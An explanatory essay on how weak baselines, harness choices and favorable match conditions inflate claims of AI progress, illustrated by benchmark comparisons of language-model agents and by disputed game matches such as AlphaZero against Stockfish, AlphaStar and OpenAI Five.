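# Weak baselines and favorable match conditions in claims of AI progress

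## What a claimed advance compares

Researchers and companies usually show that an AI system has advanced by comparing it with a baseline, which may be an older method, a rival model, a game-playing program or a person. The size of the advance depends as much on how well the baseline did as on how well the new system did, and whoever announces the advance usually has more reason to improve the new system's result than the baseline's.

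A table from R&D World (2026) has a typical example. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a system does technical jobs by typing commands into a computer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4. This 4.6-point lead can't be credited to the model alone. The first score comes from Anthropic's documentation and the second from OpenAI's launch materials, where GPT-5.5 ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding program. The table also lists Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, at 84.3. Fable 5 scores lower because a safety filter sometimes switches to an older model partway through a job, which removes 3.7 of the 4.6 points without any change to the weights.

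### Baselines, conditions and effort

A weak baseline performs worse than it could have, or worse than an available alternative would have. It might be last year's version of a program when a stronger one was already out, or a good method that nobody configured properly.

Match conditions are everything about a test apart from the competitors: time, hardware, rules, tools, interface and number of attempts. For language models that act over many steps, the condition that gets the most attention is the harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that assembles the text the model sees, passes on its tool calls, checks its outputs and decides when to retry or stop. The paper cites Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, where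 the model scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise defines a test of an "agent" as a test of the harness and the model together.

Scores also depend on computing resources and the number of attempts allowed. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and tasks, varying only the computing resources available to each task, and success rates rose with the resources. A system that succeeds on a task 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. An evaluator can therefore truthfully report 98%, 75% or 42%, depending on how success is counted.

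A comparison also depends on how much effort went into tuning each method. Most methods have settings that someone has to choose, and tuning is the search for good ones. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, used in that search. If a researcher tries two hundred settings for a new method and leaves the old one on its defaults, the result reflects the difference in tuning budgets as well as the difference between the methods.

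With a finished language model, the corresponding work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques, including better prompts, access to tools, and generating several answers and keeping the best. AISI cites research in which such techniques helped as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a setup that leaves part of its ability unused. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, told testers to use whichever version of the model and harness performs best, and to separate "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from real limits.

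### Splitting a gap into three parts

Call the new system A and the baseline B. The published test ran A under conditions a and B under conditions b. Let m stand for matched conditions, some arrangement that treats both sides fairly. Then:

**A(a) − B(b) = [A(m) − B(m)] + [B(m) − B(b)] + [A(a) − A(m)]**

The left side is the headline. The first bracket on the right is the real gap, the difference between the systems when both run under m. The second is the baseline shortfall, the points B lost because of how it was tested. The third is favorable conditions, the points A gained because of how it was tested. The equation holds for any numbers because A(m) and B(m) cancel out on the right.

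In an invented example, A scores 80 as run and 74 under matched conditions, while B, the baseline, scores 60 as run and 70 under matched conditions. Of the 20-point headline gap, 4 points are a real difference, 10 come from the weak baseline and 6 come from conditions that favored A. Announcing a 20-point advance would be arithmetically correct, but four-fifths of it would come from how the test was run.

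The last two terms can also be negative. Suppose A had scored 74 as run and could have scored 80 under matched conditions. The headline is then 14, the sum of a real gap of 10, a baseline shortfall of 10 and minus 6 for A's poor setup. The headline still overstates the real gap, but by less, because the two errors partly cancel.

A published claim normally gives only A(a) and B(b). Finding the other two values means running both systems again, which gets expensive. *When Agents Fail* (2026) did this for language models by running several models in each of several harnesses on the same tasks, four times each, so that any comparison could change either the model or the harness and keep the other fixed. Its main summary covers three models, four harnesses and six benchmarks, and required 35,472 attempts.

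### Which conditions count as matched

The choice of m is where most of the argument happens, because different choices give different real gaps from the same data. Zhang and colleagues provide numbers that show this. They tested three models in three harnesses (minimal, improved and full) on 100 programming tasks, with two runs for each combination. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5, 56.5 and 65.5. GPT-5.4 scored 55.0, 58.5 and 63.5. Now imagine an announcement that sets GLM-5.1 in the full harness against GPT-5.4 in the minimal one, for a lead of 10.5 points. The lead splits differently according to which harness one treats as the matched condition:

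| Matched harness | Real gap | Baseline shortfall | Favorable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | −2.5 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Improved | −2.0 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| Full | 2.0 | 8.5 | 0 |

GLM-5.1 is behind in two rows and ahead in one. A two-point difference on a hundred tasks could easily be chance, so I would not conclude from the table that either model is better.

 In no row, though, does the real gap come anywhere near 10.5.

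Studies disagree about how much the harness matters in general. Zhang and colleagues argue that it often matters more than the model when closely matched models are compared on long tasks. In their grid, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. They do not present that ratio as universal, and their selection pushed it up, since they chose models with similar leaderboard scores and harnesses that ranged from bare to fully equipped. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness moved pass rates by only 0 to 8 points, mostly within the range of chance, but changed the amount of text the model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Differences between benchmarks could reconcile such results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between harnesses on model rankings varied from 0.15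 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where higher values mean closer agreement.

There are two common ways to choose m. One is a same-conditions comparison, in which all competitors get the same interface, tools and budget. *Claw-Eval* (2026) is a strict example. Its harness contains no prompt, wrapper or retry rule written for a particular model, which anyone can check in the released code. *Claw-Eval* avoids commercial harnesses because they differ from one another and change with each release.

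Testing every model the same way can still put one at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the developer MiniMax measured a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one that many providers support. An evaluator who runs every model through the standard interface may therefore lower the score of MiniMax's model by that much.

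A best-against-best comparison gives each competitor the setup that suits it, within a stated budget. Without that budget, "best" would mean only the best setup that anyone had found. This kind of comparison removes the handicap, but the result now also depends on how much effort people put into each system. A company that works for three months on its own model's harness and for an afternoon on its rival's will probably find that its own model is better. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model also risks "hill-climbing", which means adjusting the setup until the score on that particular test goes up.

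A same-conditions comparison shows how models perform with the same resources. Readers who want to know what each model can achieve with good support, such as buyers or officials worried about misuse, need a best-against-best comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both for a test built from unfamiliar games. The same model scored 62.7% in the shared harness and 99.9% with its provider's own memory features. Epoch AI also uses both approaches. It runs its own tests with consistent settings across models, but takes each model's highest score on each benchmark when it combines benchmarks into an overall measure.

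### Methods, people and models

When researchers report that a new method beats an old one, they often run both themselves, so they can choose to match the conditions. The usual worry is that they tuned the two methods unequally, or that the old method was never the strongest available. A good simple baseline can undercut a claim of progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a US defense agency's speech benchmark in 1987 showed that the leading AI systems could not beat plain statistical approaches, which helped bring on a long decline in funding.

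To support a claim that AI beats people, researchers have to decide which people to test, how much practice and time to give them, and what counts as an equivalent tool. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code during its games, it cautioned that its human testers had no code interpreter and that the results reflected the model and its tools combined.

A claim that a new model beats the last one often compares a new score with an older one, and the harness may have changed in between. R&D World's table includes a note about this for Claude Opus 4.8. If the comparison is with another company's model, the evaluator may also not know which settings produced that model's published score.

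Test-data leakage and random noise can also inflate a claimed advance, and fixing the baseline corrects neither. Leakage occurs when a system has already encountered the test questions or their answers, so its score overstates its ability. Noise makes scores vary between identical runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran one model on the same 15 tasks with nothing changed, and the model's average score went from 0.733 to 0.867.

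### Measuring a gap in Elo points

Game matches produce wins, draws and losses, and people usually convert these into Elo ratings, a scale named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, A's expected score per game is

**S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

Turning this around gives the rating difference that a given score implies, a step that *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) uses to interpret matches between chess programs:

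**D = 400 · log10(S / (1 − S))**

A score of 0.5 gives a difference of 0, a score of 0.64 gives 100 points, and a score of 0.76 gives 200. The number 400 sets the scale, so a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains when describing how the same system ranks language models.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every player would change no prediction (*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, 2026). It also ignores how a score came about. Winning half the games and drawing the rest gives the same score, 0.75, as winning three-quarters and losing the rest, and both imply a lead of 191 points. The same increase in score adds more points when the score is further from 0.50. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 35 points and going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 130, while a perfect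 score gives no finite lead. Short matches also leave wide margins of error. If A wins 64 games out of 100 and loses 36, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about 32 to 176 points.

The decomposition works in these units as well. Suppose A scores 0.64 against a badly configured B, a lead of 100 points. With its settings repaired, B scores 0.58 against the original version, a lead of 56 points. If A's conditions were fair, the baseline shortfall is 56 points and the real gap is 44, so A should score about 0.56 against the repaired B. This subtraction assumes that rating differences add up across opponents, which can fail when one program is especially good against another's style of play. A direct match between A and the repaired B avoids the assumption.

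## AlphaZero against Stockfish: a disputed match and its rerun

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing millions of games against itself, starting with only the rules. Its baseline in chess was Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a contest between chess programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. One of Stockfish's original developers objected to the match settings. DeepMind later reran the match with most of them corrected, so AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish can be compared before and after the corrections.

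AlphaZero's score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, with a 95% interval from about 68 to 134. It won 25 of its 50 games with White and 3 of its 50 with Black.

Stockfish judged positions with a hand-tuned formula and relied on examining many of them, about 70 million per second in this match. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 per second, using a neural network to estimate who was winning and which moves deserved a closer look. Stockfish had 64 processor threads (streams of work that run side by side) and a 1 GB hash table, which stored positions it had already examined. AlphaZero had one machine with four TPUs, Google's custom chips for neural networks. Each program got exactly one minute per move, which Silver and colleagues called "tournament time controls".

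### The objections, setting by setting

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, responded within days in a statement that Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess* on the news site Chess.com. He called the result "not particularly meaningful" because of the time controls and Stockfish's settings. He said the match compared "apples to orangutans" and expected far more draws under normal conditions.

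Stockfish's hash table stores earlier analysis for reuse when the search reaches the same position through a different order of moves. Threads also use the table to share their results. In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* (2017), a thread started by Vincent Lejeune on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, the Stockfish developer Gary Linscott calculated that Stockfish would have overwritten its 1 GB table about once a second. He thought 32 or 64 GB would have been right. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* now suggests 64 MB per thread for games with about a minute on the clock. That comes to 4 GB for 64 threads, and DeepMind's match allowed a minute for every move rather than for the whole game.

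Stockfish's hash table was clearly too small, but it's harder to say how much this weakened its play. H. G. Muller, a moderator of the forum, estimated a loss of only 10 to 16 Elo points. According to Muller, a program plays almost as well until it has overfilled the table tenfold, which took 14 seconds here, and then loses 5 to 8 points each time the overload doubles. In a one-minute search, the overload would double twice after that point.

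Two forum members tested how much a smaller hash table weakens Stockfish. In *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought* (2018), Kai Laskos played Stockfish with a 128 MB table against Stockfish with 1 MB, at three seconds per move on one thread. Stockfish with the larger table won 189 games, lost 66 and drew 745, a lead of 43 Elo points. Laskos expected a smaller effect in the DeepMind match, which used much more powerful hardware and much longer thinking time. A user called fastgm, whose results appear in a discussion with Milos, *AlphaZero Chess test*, came closer to those conditions by giving Stockfish 8 31 threads and a fixed minute per move. With 16 GB it scored 51 points out of 100 against itself with 512 MB, winning 3 games, losing 1 and drawing 96. That is a lead of 7 Elo points, but four decisive games are too few to show whether the larger table helped. Milos also argued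 that 512 MB was a milder handicap on fastgm's slower machine than 1 GB had been on DeepMind's.

The 2017 match gave both engines a fixed minute per move, whereas in an ordinary game a player has a total amount of time and decides how to spend it. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognize critical moments and think longer about them, and the fixed time made that work useless. Romstad said its strength would "suffer significantly". AlphaZero couldn't manage its time either. Jouni Uski, a TalkChess user, thought he had evidence that the fixed time hurt Stockfish. With one second per move, Stockfish did better with a 1 MB hash table than with a 64 MB one, but with a normal clock the 64 MB version led by 42 points over 200 games. Both versions had the same clock in each match, so these results measure the value of a larger table under each clock and don't show how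 much a fixed time per move weakens Stockfish.

Romstad said that Stockfish ran with far more threads than anyone had properly tested. There is no direct measurement of how much this weakened its play. But in a 200-game test, Laskos found that the penalty for a small hash table grew to 56 points with seven threads, so the high thread count and small hash table may have made each other worse.

Stockfish 8 was about a year old when it played AlphaZero. Lejeune rated the development version at the time about 40 Elo points higher. Press coverage missed this, with ChessBase's *The future is here* (2017) describing AlphaZero's opponent as "the latest and greatest version of Stockfish".

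Stockfish apparently played without an opening book, which is a prepared store of good early moves, or endgame tables, which give the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Silver and colleagues listed both as parts of a typical chess program, in a description that focused on Stockfish, but their account of the match settings mentions neither. The tables add little playing strength. *Useful data*, from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports a gain of 10.6 Elo points, give or take 2.3, from six-piece tables over 25,892 games with about a minute on the clock.

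More games can't settle whether it was fair to run Stockfish without an opening book. AlphaZero had no book either, but it had learned which openings worked from its 44 million training games. Some forum members considered this equivalent to a book and thought Stockfish should have had one too. Another member replied that the network is not an opening book, and that DeepMind had given AlphaZero no chess-specific optimizations because it wanted a system that could learn any board game.

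DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games but only four during the match, while Stockfish ran on 64 threads, far more than a laptop had. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura mixed up training and playing when he told Doggers that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer and Stockfish something like a laptop. José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, made a better argument in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), where he pointed out that programs in TCEC all use the same processor. The match could hardly have used the same hardware for both programs, though, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero's network needed them or something similar. DeepMind had in effect attempted to compare each program at its best, but with no agreed budget and with poor settings for Stockfish.

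### Do the handicaps add up?

Lejeune argued that a proper hash table, a normal clock, an opening book and the current version would together have made Stockfish about 100 points stronger. If so, the match conditions would account for AlphaZero's entire lead.

Laskos tried to measure the combined effect of a normal clock, an opening book and endgame tables. To imitate AlphaZero's advantage, he gave one copy of Stockfish four times as much thinking time as another. The favored copy won 19 games, lost 1 and drew 20, a lead of about 168 Elo points. He then replaced the weaker copy with a Stockfish that had the same total time but also a normal clock, an opening book and endgame tables. Against this opponent, the favored copy won 3 games, lost 2 and drew 35, a lead of only 9 points.

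The drop is too large to be chance alone, even in 40-game matches. Laskos warned that it was probably exaggerated, because the book was especially effective against Stockfish itself. He also used a different set of starting positions in the second match. Another forum member, Rasmus Althoff, questioned whether the result was relevant to AlphaZero. When two copies of one program play each other, the copy that looks further ahead usually wins. Against AlphaZero, Stockfish often misjudged positions even after long analysis, so better settings might only have helped it analyze its losing moves more deeply.

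Both arguments were reasonable. If Lejeune was right, a repaired Stockfish would match AlphaZero, whereas Althoff's argument implied that AlphaZero would keep most of its lead.

### The rerun

DeepMind played the new match in early 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported it in *Science* that December.

| | 2017 match | 2018 rerun |
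|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time for each side | 1 minute per move | 3 hours, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's processing power | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables | none listed | up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's chips | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
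| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Lead in Elo points | 100 | 52 |

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero*, Stockfish's configuration followed the settings of the 2016 TCEC final. This was a good way to answer the complaints, because DeepMind could use the conditions under which Stockfish had won its title instead of deciding for itself what configuration was fair.

The last row of the table uses the standard formula to convert scores into rating differences. For 2017 it gives 400 · log10(0.64 / 0.36) = 100, and for the rerun 400 · log10(0.5745 / 0.4255) = 52. ChessBase called the rerun "roughly the same result" and reported a lead of 104 points, twice what the formula gives. This mistake makes the changes made for the rerun seem to have had no effect.

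If the 1,000 games were independent, the 95% interval for the new lead would run from 44 to 60 points. That whole range is below the 2017 interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

AlphaZero's Elo lead was 48 points smaller in the rerun, but Stockfish's bad settings in 2017 may not explain all of the difference. The share of draws also rose, from 72% to 84%, and longer games between strong programs tend to produce more draws whatever their settings. AlphaZero's record in decisive games hardly changed: it won all 28 in the first match and 155 of 161, or 96%, in the second. A player who wins 96% of decisive games will win 28 in a row about a third of the time. AlphaZero was therefore about as dominant in decisive games as before, but its Elo lead was much smaller because more games were drawn. Silver and colleagues themselves note that draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess.

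AlphaZero had changed as well. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, describes the program in the rerun as an updated version. It managed its clock by spending a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. The 2017 preprint had also reported that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so the longer games in the rerun should have increased its lead. DeepMind did not publish a match between the new AlphaZero and Stockfish with the old settings, or between the old AlphaZero and the corrected Stockfish, either of which would have helped separate these effects. The 48-point fall therefore combines the effect of correcting a weak baseline with the effects of changing AlphaZero and the length of the games.

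Romstad correctly predicted more draws, but Lejeune was wrong that Stockfish would catch up, at least when the problems with the hash table, clock and endgame tables were fixed.

### A newer version and an opening book

DeepMind tested the remaining two fixes in separate matches. In one, AlphaZero played the development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, which was close to Stockfish 9. Pete reports that the results were virtually identical to those against Stockfish 8. The newer version was about 40 points stronger against other copies of Stockfish but apparently gained little or nothing against AlphaZero, which supports Althoff's objection. Draws compress differences in results, so they could also have hidden part of a gain.

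In the other match Stockfish used an opening book called Cerebellum. Matthew Lai, a member of the AlphaZero team, explained the choice in a forum post reproduced in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019). The team expected critics to find a bad line in any book it chose and accuse it of sabotage, so it picked one that Stockfish had helped to generate.

With a fixed opening book, the programs could have repeated the same games. *Alphazero news* (Lai, 2018) reports that, to avoid this, AlphaZero picked at random for the first 30 half-moves among moves it rated within one percentage point of the best. This made the games more varied but AlphaZero somewhat weaker.

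AlphaZero still won, but Stockfish now won a substantial number of games with White. In a discussion with Lai, a forum member estimated the results from the published graph. By that estimate, Stockfish's wins with White rose from about 1% without the book to 9% with it, while its losses rose from 4% to 18%. Its score with White therefore fell slightly, from 48.5% to 45.5%. Some of the extra wins may also have come from AlphaZero's random opening moves.

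DeepMind never tested AlphaZero against a current version of Stockfish with a varied opening book, the match critics had most wanted to see. The newer Stockfish played without a book, and according to Laskos, the match with the book used Stockfish 8.

### Time odds as a way around the hardware dispute

It is hard to settle how many processor cores equal one TPU, but the rerun included matches in which this mattered less. Stockfish kept its full three hours plus 15 seconds per move, while AlphaZero got less time. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, but that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth.

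The break-even point therefore lay between 10 to 1 and 30 to 1. Cutting a program's time by a factor of ten reduces its search by about as much as moving it to a machine a tenth as fast. So hardware alone could explain AlphaZero's win only if it gave an unfair advantage of more than a factor of ten, which is hard to argue. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), compares the speed of one of these TPUs to that of a Titan V, a high-end graphics card, though it cautions that the designs are not directly comparable. ChessBase rated the Titan V about equal to a card that then cost $1,200. Stockfish ran on two 22-core server processors.

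A tenfold reduction in time is also easier to interpret than a lead of 52 Elo points, which looks small partly because most games were draws. The gap was larger in shogi, where AlphaZero won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

The time ratio at which the two engines break even depends on the starting clock. In the US Chess forum thread *AlphaZero - first true AI in chess?*, a contributor read the graph in the 2017 preprint as showing Stockfish clearly stronger at a tenth of a second per move and AlphaZero slightly ahead at one second. At one second per move, a tenfold cut in AlphaZero's time would therefore have left it behind. The 10-to-1 result applies to long games, and DeepMind obtained it against Stockfish 8 without an opening book.

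### How much of the lead survived

The main remaining dispute was over how much the games varied. Laskos argued that two programs that always start from the normal position and usually choose the same moves may play much the same game many times. In an extreme case, one program always wins with White and draws with Black, so it scores 75% whether the match lasts two games or two thousand, and the extra games add no information. To the extent that games repeated in the rerun, the interval of 44 to 60 points is too narrow.

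AlphaZero also won the matches DeepMind ran from 12 common human openings and from the 50 openings of the 2016 TCEC final. Laskos distrusted the human openings, which he thought suited AlphaZero, but accepted the TCEC set as properly varied. In the 100 games that DeepMind released from the TCEC openings, AlphaZero won 17, lost 8 and drew 75, a lead of 31 Elo points with a confidence interval from about −2 to 66. Lai replied that many TCEC openings give one side a large advantage from the start, so the stronger program loses games it would otherwise draw, which shrinks the measured gap. Both points are sound, and they leave the size of AlphaZero's lead uncertain by a few tens of points.

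Outsiders could not settle the matter themselves. DeepMind released 210 chess games, up from the ten AlphaZero wins it had published in 2017, but Lai confirmed in *Alphazero news* (2018) that it did not release the games with the opening book. DeepMind did not release the program either.

AlphaZero remained stronger than Stockfish 8 after every correction that DeepMind tested, but it lost some games, and its measured lead fell by about half. Laskos suspected that Stockfish 10, which was new when the *Science* paper appeared, would have been a fair match for AlphaZero from varied openings. The nearest independent test used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Stockfish beat Leela 50.5 to 49.5 in the TCEC final that ended in February 2019.

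## Matches against human players: opponent, interface and rules

DeepMind could correct Stockfish's settings and repeat its match against AlphaZero, but organizers can't strengthen a human opponent this way. A human player also has to read a screen and use their hands, while the program exchanges data with the game directly. The organizers still decide who plays, how the program sees and acts, which parts of the game to allow, and how much each side can learn about the other beforehand. All four choices have caused disputes about well-known matches.

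### A weaker opponent than advertised

Arthur Samuel of IBM started writing a checkers program in the 1950s as an experiment in machine learning. In 1962 the program won a publicized game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players".

The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a 1997 account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who disputes both descriptions. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, four years after the game. No recognized master had ever won that championship, and Nealey did not play in the major events. Schaeffer thinks Nealey's reputation came from beating local players.

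Schaeffer also checked the game with Chinook, a much stronger checkers program that his group wrote. The position was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he gave up the last piece guarding his back row. Samuel's program later made its own serious mistake, which would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. Nealey wrote afterwards that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep".

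In a six-game rematch by mail the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five, which left him and the program level over seven games. Masters did much better against the program. According to Schaeffer, it played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the 1966 world championship, and lost all eight. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, gives a slightly different record, in which Hellman won four mail games in 1965 and drew one hurried game at the board. Samuel wrote there that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

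The report that the program had beaten a master was therefore false, and Samuel's paper contradicted it. The story spread anyway, and a 1979 book called an improved version of the program "virtually unbeatable". Researchers largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding council why it had rejected his proposal to study AI through checkers. The reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer had a personal reason to dispute the story, but the published moves and Samuel's paper support him. The program Chinook took the world title in 1994, when its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of ill health after six draws.

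### Faster hands and a wider view

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player chooses one of three "races" with different units, and most professionals specialize in one. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, first Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each 5–0. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) said the matches took place "under professional match conditions" and without any game restrictions.

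TLO was a weaker baseline than he would have been at his best, because all the games used the Protoss race and he normally played Zerg. DeepMind still rated his Protoss play at the level of Grandmaster, the game's top league. MaNa was a Protoss specialist and one of the ten strongest in the world, so this objection does not apply to the second match.

The interface was a problem in both matches. A human player sees one screenful of the map at a time and has to use actions to move a camera to see the rest. AlphaStar instead received a list of all visible units across the map, though enemy units that its own forces couldn't see stayed hidden, as they do for people. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought the wide view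 was still probably a significant advantage because AlphaStar could control units in several places at once.

DeepMind also argued that AlphaStar was slower than its opponents. It averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had raised his average, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

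The bursts matter because a few seconds of combat can decide a game. In the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar, MaNa's peak rate over five seconds was 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar's was 495. But Korzekwa found that MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle and consisted mostly of precise commands.

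Korzekwa then examined 15 replays of matches between professionals. The players' peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350, and he could not confirm that anyone had exceeded about 450 without padding. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every win over MaNa. Korzekwa decided by eye which actions belonged to combat and says he is not an expert at the game, so these numbers are approximate. The difference is still large enough to support his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the match.

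DeepMind disagreed. It had trained another version that used the in-game camera and was almost as strong on its internal leaderboard. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its click rate, reactions or view of the map. The camera version's performance was weak evidence about speed, since restricting the camera does not stop a program from acting in bursts of superhuman speed.

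A prototype of the camera version then lost an exhibition game to MaNa, who found a tactic that it handled badly. Many viewers concluded that the wide view had decided the earlier match, but the prototype had also trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Agents with that little training had lost 94% of their games against those agents. MaNa had also gained experience from five earlier games. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the most likely causes, but could not rule out that all the agents had weaknesses that a good player would soon find.

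### AlphaStar under tighter limits

DeepMind later tested a new version on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported the results in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2019).

| | December 2018 | Battle.net, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map | In-game camera |
| Action limit | Looser | 22 actions per five seconds |
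| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | 1 | 4 |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players chosen by the matchmaking system |
| Training | 14 days | 44 days |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

AlphaStar's ratings are a better measure of its skill than its number of wins, because the matchmaking system looks for opponents of similar strength. It reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and higher than those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

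The new limit of 264 actions per minute is looser than it sounds, because each action can count as up to three on the game's own counter, according to DeepMind's second announcement, *AlphaStar* (October 2019). In practice, AlphaStar's average rate of effective actions was now slightly higher than that of human players (187 against 165 per minute for Protoss) and its peaks were much lower, which reversed the pattern from December.

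Vinyals and colleagues also measured how some of the limits affected performance. Using the camera reduced an early version's win rate against one of the game's built-in bots from 96% to 87%. In a set of smaller training runs, halving the action limit lowered AlphaStar's rating by only 4 Elo points, while removing the limit lowered it by 148. They suggest that agents without a limit used their training to refine unit control instead of learning varied strategies. This gives some support to DeepMind's claim that AlphaStar did not depend on speed. But the ratings came from games against other AI agents, so they don't show how much extra speed helps against a person.

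Unlike a person, AlphaStar could still select any set of units anywhere on the map, and it could target places outside its camera view more accurately. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, because it had learned from human games. TLO, the professional player who approved the limits, was by then a member of the team and an author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues disclosed this, and added that there is no universally accepted idea of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers.

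DeepMind was wrong to say that the interface in the December matches met professional conditions. It later supported a strong but more modest claim under fairer rules. As a check on its method, DeepMind calculated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, which was higher than AlphaStar's rating with any race. By the paper's formula, AlphaStar would have had about a 46% chance of beating him in a single game when playing Protoss and about 19% when playing Zerg. The December and later versions differed in more than their limits, so these figures do not measure how much the wide view and fast bursts helped in December. They do mean that DeepMind had not shown that the version with fairer limits could beat top professionals.

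### A smaller version of the game

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one hero. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) called it the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game.

OpenAI Five and its human opponents played a reduced version of Dota 2, with restrictions listed in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. Hand-written rules, rather than the trained network, set the order in which OpenAI Five's heroes bought items and learned abilities.

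The hero limit simplified the selection of heroes before the game, when teams choose in turn and try to build good combinations and counter the other side's. Irpan (2019), in *openai finals*, calculated that 17 heroes allow about 9.8 million line-ups. An earlier version of OpenAI Five had chosen its heroes by evaluating every line-up, and Irpan assumed that this version did too. The same calculation for 117 heroes gives about 45 quadrillion line-ups, too many to check one by one. The limit also prevented OG from using strategies that relied on the excluded heroes.

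OpenAI had tried to expand the pool by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. Its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI believed more work could solve this. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by a group building a similar system, called the small hero pool OpenAI Five's major limitation.

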